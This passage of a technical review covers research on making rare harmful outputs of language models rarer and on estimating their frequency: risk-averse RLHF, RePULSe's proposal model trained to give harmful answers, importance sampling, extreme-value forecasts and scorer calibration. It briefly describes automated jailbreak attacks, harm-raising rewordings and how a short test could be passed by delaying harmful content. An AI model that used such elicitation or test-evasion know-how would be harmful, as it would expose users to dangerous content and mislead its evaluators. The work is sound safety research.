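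The table shows results on the BeaverTails test prompts, with standard deviations over three seeds in brackets. The last two columns compare each model with Safe RLHF, and positive numbers mean less harm. The researchers did not normalise the weights, so these numbers are not in ordinary cost points, and the final column cannot be compared between rows.

| Model | Share of safe answers | Improvement in average cost | Improvement in its own risk measure |
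|---|---|---|---|
| Before Safe RLHF or RAD | 0.55 (0.00) | -138.5 (2.5) | |
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 (0.00) | 0 | |
| RAD, uniform | 0.92 (0.05) | 7.9 (11.2) | 7.9 (11.2) |
| RAD, 90% quantile | 0.88 (0.10) | -66.1 (46.7) | -3.0 (10.9) |
| RAD, CVaR | 0.97 (0.00) | -12.5 (2.8) | 56.6 (10.4) |
| RAD, linear | 0.94 (0.03) | -7.3 (7.6) | -0.5 (11.6) |
| RAD, Wang | 0.96 (0.00) | 5.7 (5.0) | 27.9 (15.0) |
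| RAD, power | 0.96 (0.01) | -3.5 (6.3) | 9.5 (8.7) |
| RAD, exponential | 0.96 (0.01) | 8.2 (11.0) | 22.2 (10.0) |

The CVaR version has the clearest advantage. It reduces the share of unsafe answers from 7% to 3%, and its gain in the worst tenth is more than five times the standard deviation. Relative to the starting model, it appears to have improved the worst tenth by about 1.7 times as much as Safe RLHF did, but its average cost fell by about 9% less. A method that stops rewarding extra safety in already safe answers should produce this pattern.

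The CVaR version is also somewhat less helpful than Safe RLHF. The reward model scored its answers below Safe RLHF's more often than above them, as it did for the linear and 90% quantile versions. The other four versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The exponential version may be the better choice for a general assistant, since it has nearly the same share of safe answers as the CVaR version without the loss of helpfulness.

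Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD models consistently give a higher share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, but two of the seven versions have a lower average share. The uniform version, which compares whole distributions without favouring the tail, is indistinguishable from Safe RLHF. The version aimed at the 90% quantile varies widely between seeds and does not beat Safe RLHF even on that quantile. The benefit therefore seems to come from weighting the tail, and dominance itself has little detectable effect in these experiments.

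There are two reasons for caution about the CVaR result. RAD and Safe RLHF use different training algorithms, so the constraint is not the only difference. The same cost model also supplied the training signal and judged the answers, and its threshold between safe and unsafe is uncertain. Chittepu and colleagues say they followed Safe RLHF's procedure for cost models, but they also say they used the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which does not give a score of zero a fixed meaning. If they left out the safety labels, 0.97 is the share of answers below a somewhat arbitrary score.

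### HarmBench and an independent judge

The researchers also tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, which they had not used to train or select any model. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini compared two models' answers and chose the less harmful answer or declared a tie.

All versions of RAD beat the starting model, winning between 67% and 77% of comparisons. Safe RLHF won 68% against the same model, so most of the benefit comes from having some constraint on harm. The direct comparisons between RAD and Safe RLHF are much closer. The last column gives the standard deviation of the margin in brackets. It can be calculated from the published standard deviations of wins, ties and losses because the three percentages add up to 100%.

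| RAD version against Safe RLHF | Wins | Ties | Losses | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% | -1.8 (3.4) |
| 90% quantile | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% | 7.8 (11.4) |
| CVaR | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% | 3.7 (14.3) |
| Linear | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% | 5.3 (14.5) |
| Wang | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% | -0.8 (9.1) |
| Power | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% | 9.7 (4.6) |
| Exponential | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% | 8.1 (5.9) |

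The CVaR version's lead of 3.7 points is about a quarter of its standard deviation between seeds, so another three runs could easily reverse it. The evidence for the power and exponential versions is stronger, with leads of about 3.6 and 2.4 standard errors, but with only three runs the conventional 5% significance level requires 4.3. Testing seven versions also raises the chance that one will do well by luck. Chittepu and colleagues take these results as evidence that emphasising the tail makes a model more robust to unfamiliar prompts. The results favour this conclusion, but more seeds are needed to establish it.

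A direct test of the tail would score the severity of each HarmBench answer with an independent judge, then compare the worst tenth from each model. This would test the CVaR version on the outcome it was trained to improve. Running more seeds would not be enough, because win rates don't measure severity here either.

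## Failures too rare to appear in training: sampling them on purpose

Putting more weight on the tail does not help with a failure that never appears in a training batch. Suppose a model gives one dangerous answer in 10,000 and trains on batches of 64. About one batch in 156 will contain such an answer. In the others, the worst tenth consists of six merely poor answers, and a tail objective trains the model only on those. In the GPT-2 film-review run of risk-averse RLHF, which used about 24,800 answers, a failure this rare would have appeared two or three times on average, and in about one such run in 12 it would never have appeared.

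Training also slows down as the bad answer becomes rarer. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the bad one has probability $p$. Under the exact gradient of the average reward, with no KL penalty, the log-odds of the bad answer fall at a rate roughly proportional to $p$. Cutting $p$ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about ten times as many steps as cutting it from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and the next tenfold cut takes about ten times as many again. In a real model, no update acts directly on a failure that never appears among the samples, though it can still become rarer because other answers become more likely or because the model generalises from similar bad answers.

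*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Stephen Zhao and three colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) changes the sampling by training a second language model to give low-scoring answers. The method, RePULSe, then makes those answers less likely under the main model. The sampler in CeSoR, the algorithm behind risk-averse RLHF's schedule, needs a setting that researchers can adjust to produce bad outcomes directly. A language model has no obvious such setting, so RePULSe has to learn the sampler.

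### A second model that gives bad answers

Statisticians call the second model a proposal, because one draws samples from it in place of the distribution one is really interested in. Here that distribution is

$$T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-\gamma\, r(x,y)}.$$

$T$ multiplies the model's current probability of each answer by a factor that grows as the score falls, and $\gamma$ controls how steeply it grows. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the model's answers scores -6 and the rest score 4. With $\gamma = 1$, the factor for the bad answer is about 22,000 times as large as the factor for a good one, so the bad answer makes up 69% of $T$.

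Because $T$ includes the main model's own probabilities, it gives more weight to bad answers that the model might give, and it changes as the model learns. In limited tests, a fixed version of $T$ based on the model before training did worse.

Sampling from $T$ exactly is impractical because it would require scoring every possible answer. The proposal $\pi_{\text{low}}$, which can start as a copy of the main model, learns to imitate $T$ instead. At each step it writes four or five answers to every prompt in the batch. Each answer receives the weight

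$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-\gamma\, r(x,y)}}{\pi_{\text{low}}(y \mid x)},$$

and the weights for each prompt are then rescaled to add up to one. Dividing by $\pi_{\text{low}}$ corrects for the proposal's own habits, so an answer that it gives too often counts for less each time. The table works through three invented answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Score | Probability under the main model | Probability under the proposal | Weight at $\gamma = 1$ | Weight at $\gamma = 2$ |
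|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -5 | 0.1% | 20% | 70% | 91% |
| B | -5 | 0.01% | 20% | 7% | 9% |
| C | 3 | 50% | 10% | 23% | 0.01% |

A and B are equally bad, but A gets ten times the weight because the main model is ten times as likely to give it. C is harmless and loses almost all its weight when $\gamma$ rises to 2. Zhao and colleagues generally found that $\gamma$ worked best between 5 and 30, depending on the scale of the reward model's scores.

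The same weights train the proposal to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, \pi_{\text{low}})$. This is large whenever $T$ contains answers that the proposal almost never gives, so the proposal has to cover many kinds of bad answer. If it minimised $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{low}} \,\|\, T)$ instead, it could settle on a few. The simplest training rule makes an answer more likely even when all the samples for a prompt are identical, so the proposal can get stuck on that answer. RePULSe adds a second term that cancels the update in that case.

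### Making those answers less likely

The main model meanwhile writes its own answers and learns from them by RLOO, as in ordinary RLHF. RePULSe adds a second term to the update, which follows the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(G(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] \;-\; c\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim T}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $G$ is the reward after the KL penalty, $b$ is the average for the other answers to the same prompt, and $c$ sets the strength of the new term. The new term lowers the log-probability of the proposal's answers in proportion to their weights. In the example with two possible answers, it reduces the log-odds of failure at a roughly constant rate, however rare failure has become, so each tenfold reduction in the probability of failure takes about as long as the one before. The best values of $c$ were usually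 0.1 to 0.2. Higher values reduced the average reward too much, and lower values left more bad outputs.

Zhao and colleagues first tried something closer to ordinary reinforcement learning on the proposal's answers, comparing each answer's score with the average score. Nearly all of these answers were bad, so training made the less bad ones more likely, and the main model quickly learned to give poor answers. Risk-averse RLHF could fail in a similar way.

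RePULSe rescales the weights for each prompt to add up to one, so it trains on the per-prompt tail. The drawback is that the new term is equally strong on every prompt, even if all the sampled answers are fine, whereas the main evaluation counts failures pooled across prompts. A version of $T$ that included only answers below a fixed threshold would avoid this problem, but it performed worse in limited tests. The researchers suspect that it gives too little guidance towards the very worst answers. It also gives no guidance when no sampled answer falls below the threshold.

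Lowering one answer's probability necessarily raises others. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024) criticises earlier training losses that lower the probability of unwanted outputs because they do not control the resulting distribution. *SPS* (2026) shows that pushing down unlikely answers tends to concentrate probability on the likeliest one. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. A single large update to lower the last one, with a step of size 1 applied directly to the scores that the model converts into probabilities, gives 65.3%, 34.4% and 0.2%. The middle answer loses almost five percentage points although nothing was wrong with it. A KL penalty counteracts this effect, and RePULSe's main experiments used fairly strong KL penalties.

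### Penalising low scores without searching for them

A simpler way to discourage bad answers is to transform the reward and leave the sampling alone:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - c\, e^{-\gamma\, r(x,y)}.$$

With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, the added penalty lowers a score of 5 to 4.8, a score of -5 to -9.5 and a score of -10 to -30. It has the same form as the exponential utility that Dorka used with quantile reward models.

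Zhao and colleagues show that RePULSe's update is equal, on average, to such a transformation with a different strength for each prompt. In the threshold version, if a prompt's failures have a total probability of $P$, the equivalent penalty for each failure is $c/P$, so a failure with probability 1 in 10,000 incurs a penalty of $10{,}000c$. With samples from the main model, most batches would contain no failure, and very occasionally one would produce an enormous penalty. Samples from a good proposal provide the same push at every step. The reward-transformation baseline leaves out the division by $P$, so its penalties do not grow as failures become rarer.

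The other baselines were unmodified RLOO and PPO, plus a version of RePULSe that used the main model as its own proposal. The researchers regard risk-averse RLHF, the CVaR method of Chaudhary and colleagues, as a variant of this last baseline because it also selects bad answers from the main model's samples. They expect it to have the same shortage of bad answers. The argument is persuasive for rare failures, but they did not test it by running risk-averse RLHF.

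A coarse tail objective that also penalises milder failures may still help with worse failures that are rarely sampled in training. In a preliminary test of a fixed penalty below a threshold, penalising every answer that scored below -3 reduced answers below -5 more than penalising only those below -5 did. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model generalised from the milder, more common failures.

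### From two-word answers to small chat models

The smallest experiment used DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, and scored its outputs with a toxicity classifier. The model completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and an output was bad if it contained a word from a fixed list, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, the researchers could calculate the probability of a bad one almost exactly instead of estimating it from samples. RLOO and PPO lowered that probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward.

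This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, and the word list is a different criterion from the classifier's score. But it is poor evidence about chat, because without a KL penalty the trained model's typical completions included "member member".

The main experiments used two small chat models and 20,000 training prompts, a mixture of ordinary questions and prompts written to elicit harm.

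| | SmolLM experiment | Llama experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | SmolLM-135M-Instruct (135 million parameters) | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (1 billion) |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Maximum length of answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Score that counts as failure | below -5 | below -7 |
| Answers evaluated per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs per setting | 10 | 5 |
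| Tail used for CVaR | worst 0.01% | worst 0.3% |

The researchers compared failure frequency with average return, which is the reward minus the KL penalty. With this penalty, once training has reached the best possible return, any further reduction in failures lowers the return. The useful test is therefore whether a method produces fewer failures at the same return. RePULSe improved this trade-off in both experiments, although for SmolLM only where failures were already rarest. Measuring CVaR led to similar conclusions. The risk-averse RLHF experiments did not compare methods at equal return.

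The paper plots the failure probabilities and returns but does not give numbers for them before and after training. Failure rates were probably around 0.01% for SmolLM and 0.3% for Llama, judging by the CVaR levels, which the researchers chose so that the answers in each tail had scores similar to those of the failures.

At a failure rate of 0.01%, an evaluation of 50,000 answers contains about five failures, so each SmolLM run gives only a rough estimate, and having ten runs is very important. The Llama estimates are steadier, with about 30 failures per run, but failures that common would also appear in ordinary training, about once every four batches of 80 answers. The SmolLM experiment is closer to the problem RePULSe is meant to solve, since only about one in 40 of its batches of 250 would contain a failure.

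SmolLM's answers also stopped after 20 tokens. After training, its reply to a request about stealing cryptocurrency began by praising the question and explaining that it was a neutral AI, then ended mid-sentence. Such a short test measures how an answer opens, so a model could pass it by delaying harmful content.

Zhao and colleagues also tested resistance to an automated attack, which adds optimised text to a harmful request to make the model comply. They attacked ten prompts, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and counted an attack as successful if even one answer scored below the failure threshold. This standard is strict, because an attack would succeed about 63% of the time if each answer had only a 0.1% chance of failing, and about 10% of the time if the chance were 0.01%.

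RePULSe appeared to lower the attack's success rate relative to the baselines. For Llama, this was mainly at higher values of $c$. Each run used only ten prompts, so one prompt changes its success rate by ten percentage points. The result suggests some added robustness to this attack but provides little evidence about other attacks.

### What the search costs and what it can miss

RePULSe needs a set of answers from each model at every step, which roughly doubles the computation, so the baselines made four passes through the training prompts and RePULSe made two. RePULSe still did better in the main experiments, where strong KL penalties meant that training was nearly finished after two passes. With weaker penalties, it could still beat baselines that had made two passes, but it fell far behind those that had made four. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake them with enough training,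 but they have not shown this for these models. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better with ordinary RLHF until its progress levels off.

The proposal model is also dangerous, because it learns to comply with harmful requests. The small models in these experiments could do little damage, but a capable one would need protection against theft or leaks.

An answer counts as bad if the reward model gives it a low score. Zhao and colleagues set the failure thresholds low after reading samples, so that most answers below them were egregiously bad. They accepted that this would miss some harmful answers, because higher thresholds would have included many that were only nonsensical or irrelevant. The proposal also learns to produce low-scoring answers that aren't harmful, and on harmless prompts its answers tend towards nonsense. It isn't trained to produce dangerous answers that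 the reward model scores highly.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) addresses that opposite error, where a scorer matches the true reward on typical outputs but scores a few rare ones too high. Its method samples answers that could expose such errors, so that new labels can correct the scorer. Combining this search with RePULSe's would be a natural next step, since RePULSe alone cannot correct its reward model.

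The proposal has to find bad answers before it can learn to give more of them. If it starts as a copy of a model that fails once in 10,000 answers and draws five answers to a prompt on each of two passes, its initial chance of finding a failure on that prompt is about 0.1%. Graded scores help the proposal move from good answers to mediocre ones and then to bad ones, and it can apply what it learns to other prompts. A failure without these intermediate steps, such as one wrong dose in an otherwise excellent medical answer, would be much harder to find. Zhao and colleagues expect this problem to grow as the starting model improves, and leave better ways of exploring to future work. The method also searches only for answers to the prompts it is given, so it can't find a failure triggered by an unusual question unless that question is already in the training set.

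Some work from 2026 might make the search easier, although it mostly concerns finding or measuring failures. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that unsafe answers can persist in the long tail after safety training, and finds them by sampling more varied answers to a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. A proposal initialised from such an altered model would produce failures from the start. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use no second model and devote more samples to partial answers that seem likely to end badly. Any of these methods could in principle supply the bad answers for RePULSe's update, but this would need to be tested in training experiments,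 preferably on models with more than 1 billion parameters.

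## Estimating how often a rare bad answer will occur

To show that training has made a failure rarer, researchers have to measure its frequency before and after. A few hundred answers are enough if the model fails one time in ten. For failures as rare as the ones RePULSe targets, counting takes a great deal of computation, and most safety tests include far too few answers.

### What a clean test rules out

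Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and none of them is unacceptable. If its failure frequency is $p$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. That probability is 5% when $p$ is about 3 in 10,000, so the test rules out any higher frequency with 95% confidence. The same reasoning gives an upper bound for any large number of answers $n$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

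At a billion answers a day, a frequency of 3 in 10,000 would still mean 300,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would require testing three billion answers and finding no failures. The bound also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what users ask and that the scorer catches every failure.

Comparing two models is harder still. If a tail objective reduces the failure frequency from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, a test needs about 470,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

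Many safety tests also take only one answer to each prompt, so they give almost no information about the per-prompt tail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026), Rico Angell and colleagues gave five open chat models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They took one answer in which the model chose the most probable token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

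| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one attempt but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000.

A small language model judged these answers, and with so many attempts even rare mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests. For Olmo, if the judge's mistakes were spread evenly across requests, wrongly flagging 2 harmless answers in 100,000 would account for the whole 17.9%, so its error rate on Olmo's answers is probably no higher than that. Other models' refusals may be harder to judge.

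### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast how a model will behave over many more queries. They start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that the model's answer to that query shows a particular behaviour.

A query's elicitation probability can sometimes be measured even if the behaviour never appears. If the behaviour is writing one fixed sentence, a single pass through the model gives the probability of each token, and multiplying these gives the elicitation probability. This could be one in a million for a query that nobody has seen fail.

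The more queries a model receives, the higher the largest elicitation probability among them tends to be. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, describes how it grows. For many distributions, the largest of a great number of independent draws follows one of three general shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and assume that the highest scores follow one of these shapes, the Gumbel distribution. In its tail, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the top score by the same amount. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches, this means that

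$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}.$$

They estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in queries then shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the next two tenfold increases do the same, the exponent falls to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is therefore $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%, even if no test query produced a bad answer more than once in 10,000 attempts.

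In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, up to 900 times as many as they had tested. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. The log-normal method fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of extrapolating from the riskiest ones.

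| Quantity forecast | Error, extreme-value method | Error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Largest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that the behaviour occurs at least once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts of the largest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. A low forecast makes a model look safer than it is. With larger tests of 1,000 queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

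The chance of at least one very bad answer can be high even if no single query is very risky, because small risks add up over many queries.

A fixed sentence is a crude stand-in for harmful help, which can take many forms. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the largest elicitation probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude. This is much smaller than 1.7, but there was also less room for error because 100 answers cannot reveal very small probabilities. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the largest probability would exceed one half.

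These forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if users adapt their queries to the model or the product is put to a new use. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would also extend the curve by six orders of magnitude, twice as far as any forecast tested in these experiments.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

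Importance sampling gets around the shortage of failures by sampling from a different model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues make the second model by altering the original's internal activations. Let $\pi$ be the original model, $q$ the altered one, and $h(y)$ equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With $k$ answers from the altered model, the estimated failure frequency for prompt $x$ is

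$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose the original model can fail only by giving answer A, which it does once in 10,000 attempts. The altered model gives A 20% of the time, which is 2,000 times as often, so each A counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. If 100 of its 500 answers are A, the total is 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to be equally precise.

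Real models can fail in many ways, and the altered model may make some of those failures rarer. Suppose the original also gives a different bad answer, B, once in 10,000 attempts, but the altered model gives B only once in 100,000. The true failure frequency is now 2 in 10,000. In 199 out of 200 tests of 500 answers, B never appears and the estimate is about half the true value. In the other test, a single B counts as ten failures and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all of them are too low, and this can't be detected from a typical sample because it contains no B.

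A more strongly altered model fails more often but differs more from the original, so the corrections vary more. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests to choose how strongly to alter the model. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they report that 500 answers were enough to estimate frequencies of around 1 in 10,000.

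The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures. Each reference estimate came from 10,000 ordinary answers. If a request's true failure frequency is 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size contains one failure on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests where the reference found no failures, so the remaining reference estimates at this frequency would average 1.6 in 10,000. Even when the reference sample contains ten failures, the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 18 in 10,000.

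Their method also works for harmless prompts. They estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was bigger for flattery, which was rarer.

How often a model fails on one request is a poor guide to how often it fails on rewordings of that request. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure frequency was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. The lower figure is far too small for the reference samples to confirm, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings often produced harmful answers.

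They also used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest frequencies among the rest, with good results. But the split was random, so the "unseen" requests could include different wordings of requests in the 30%.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tests importance sampling on much rarer events. The researchers note that the earlier method needs examples of a failure before it can find more. Their method instead trains the altered model with a score that rises as an answer gets closer to the event. They tested it on more than 300 events, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. The events' frequencies were estimated independently, and some were as low as one in a billion.

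Their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at estimating how often particular tokens appeared, when that frequency was below 1 in 10 million. This figure accounts for training the altered model. The estimates are still rough. With GPT-2 and 128 answers per estimate, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true frequency. The presence of a token is also much easier to define and check than harmful advice.

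Other approaches, such as the weighted-ensemble method of Liu, Didier and colleagues, sample only from the original model, which avoids any mismatch between two models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses chains of small changes to whole answers. When Yang and colleagues tried that approach, it never reached events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

There isn't yet a standard way to score estimates of how often a rare bad answer will occur. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a measure that reflects the consequences of error. An underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can cause false alarms and waste auditing effort.

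### How much the estimate depends on the prompts

Estimating how often a model fails overall requires a distribution of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) defines one mathematically, so that anyone can reproduce it. Its method, RareTrap, converts 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, using a small "surrogate" language model's representation of its vocabulary. The prompts are closer to random strings of tokens than to users' questions.

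They measured two behaviours that waste computing resources: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that are almost entirely repetition. Neither is harmful in the sense used in the other experiments, but both have a score that rises gradually towards the extreme. RareTrap needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

The method breaks one small probability into several larger ones. For Qwen3-14B, with the model serving as its own surrogate, the calculation went as follows:

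1. Among the answers to 1,000 random prompts, the longest tenth had at least 440 tokens.
2. RareTrap made small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts and kept only changes that still led to answers of at least 440 tokens. The longest tenth of the new answers had at least 645.
3. After another round starting from those prompts, 33.1% of answers reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.331$, or 0.33%. It took 2,800 answers. Ordinary sampling with the same number would have found about nine failures, so the method has only a small advantage here. It becomes more useful at lower frequencies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was 0.034% from 3,700 answers, and ordinary sampling with that many would find only about one failure. Eshra and colleagues checked four of their configurations against ordinary sampling and found close agreement,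 but they did not check any of their lowest estimates this way.

The table shows how the frequency of answers with at least 20,000 tokens changes with the model and the source of the prompts.

| Model | Prompts from the model itself as surrogate | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
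| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Changing the prompts makes Nemotron's estimate almost 60 times smaller and Mistral's nearly five times larger, which moves Nemotron from far worse than Mistral to much better. With the Qwen3-0.6B prompts, the ten open models' estimates range from 0.13%, for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, to 100%. GPT-5.4's estimate on those prompts, at its highest reasoning effort, is 1.3%. The low figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is hard to compare with the others because the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts.

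Eshra and colleagues describe their results as reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Such estimates would require data closer to real user traffic.

### Calibrating an automatic scorer against people

A scorer's errors matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, and a scorer catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. It flags about 11 of every 10,000 answers, and one of those is likely to be harmful. If training then halves the true frequency of harmful answers, the frequency measured by the scorer falls by 4%.

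People can easily check the few answers that the scorer flags. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among thousands of answers that the scorer passed. Even if people rated 10,000 of those and found nothing wrong, the miss rate could still be 3 in 10,000.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use human ratings to set a cutoff on an automatic score. They don't try to correct the score itself. Both people and the scorer rate toxicity, with higher numbers for worse answers, and the aim is to keep the CVaR of the human ratings below a target. Calibration has four steps:

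1. Sample a set of answers to each of many prompts, and collect human and automatic ratings for every answer.
2. For a trial cutoff, discard the answers with automatic scores at or above it. Record the worst human rating among the answers that remain for each prompt.
3. Calculate the CVaR of those worst ratings across prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Raise the cutoff until the result would exceed the target, and keep the highest cutoff that stays within it.

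Suppose the target is a CVaR of at most 0.25. If a cutoff of 0.4 gives a CVaR of 0.20 with a margin of 0.03, it passes because the total is 0.23. If a cutoff of 0.6 gives a CVaR of 0.27, it fails even without a margin. For each new prompt, the system samples answers until one scores below the chosen cutoff. If half of all answers score below it, this takes two attempts on average.

The guarantee holds no matter how poorly the scorer agrees with people, because the cutoff depends on the human ratings of the answers that pass. A poor scorer leads to a stricter cutoff and more discarded answers. The recommended version is proved only in the limit of many calibration prompts, but Chen and colleagues also give two more cautious versions that hold for any number of prompts. The guarantee applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the calibration set.

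Chen and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to generate answers to 10,000 RealToxicityPrompts openings. They used a toxicity classifier called Detoxify in place of human raters, and retrained a biased copy of it to serve as the automatic scorer. The method kept the tail within the target and discarded fewer answers when the two classifiers agreed more closely. The experiment confirms the mathematics but does not test the method on real disagreement between a scorer and people.

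The smallest tail was the worst tenth of prompts, about 600 of the 6,000 calibration prompts. The worst 1 in 10,000 would contain less than one prompt. Calibrating a scorer for failures that rare would require human ratings for hundreds of thousands of prompts, or a way to choose the most informative answers for people to rate.

### Comparing two training objectives

No published comparison of a tail objective with ordinary RLHF seems to use any of these methods. Eshra and colleagues suggest measuring a model again after fixing a problem, but they don't do it. The nearest case is RePULSe's two-token experiment, in which Zhao and colleagues directly calculated the probability of a bad output for each training method. This required running the model on each of about 50,000 possible first tokens. Adding a third token would require about 2.5 billion runs, so the approach can't extend to real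 answers.

Any comparison would need several training runs for each objective, with the same prompts and scorer for every model, preferably a scorer not used in training.

Elicitation forecasts would also need token probabilities from each model, or many sampled answers to every query, and their errors would hide all but large differences between models. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to predict which of two query-writing models would find the riskier query for a given budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, while always making the more common choice would have been right 54% of the time. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Forecasts for two models on identical queries might do better, since some errors would cancel. A fixed target sentence would be a poor choice for comparing models, because training could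 make that sentence rarer while leaving other wordings of the same harmful answer just as likely.

Importance sampling seems better suited to comparing the two models, provided that the weights of both are available. One set of answers from an altered model can be used to estimate both failure rates, because each answer's probability under either model is easy to calculate. In the example with answer A, if a tail objective halved the answer's probability, its estimated frequency would also halve, with no sampling noise in the ratio. The altered model would have to produce the kinds of failure found in both models. If it were made from the ordinary RLHF model, it could miss new kinds of failure that the tail objective had introduced, which would make that objective look better than it is.

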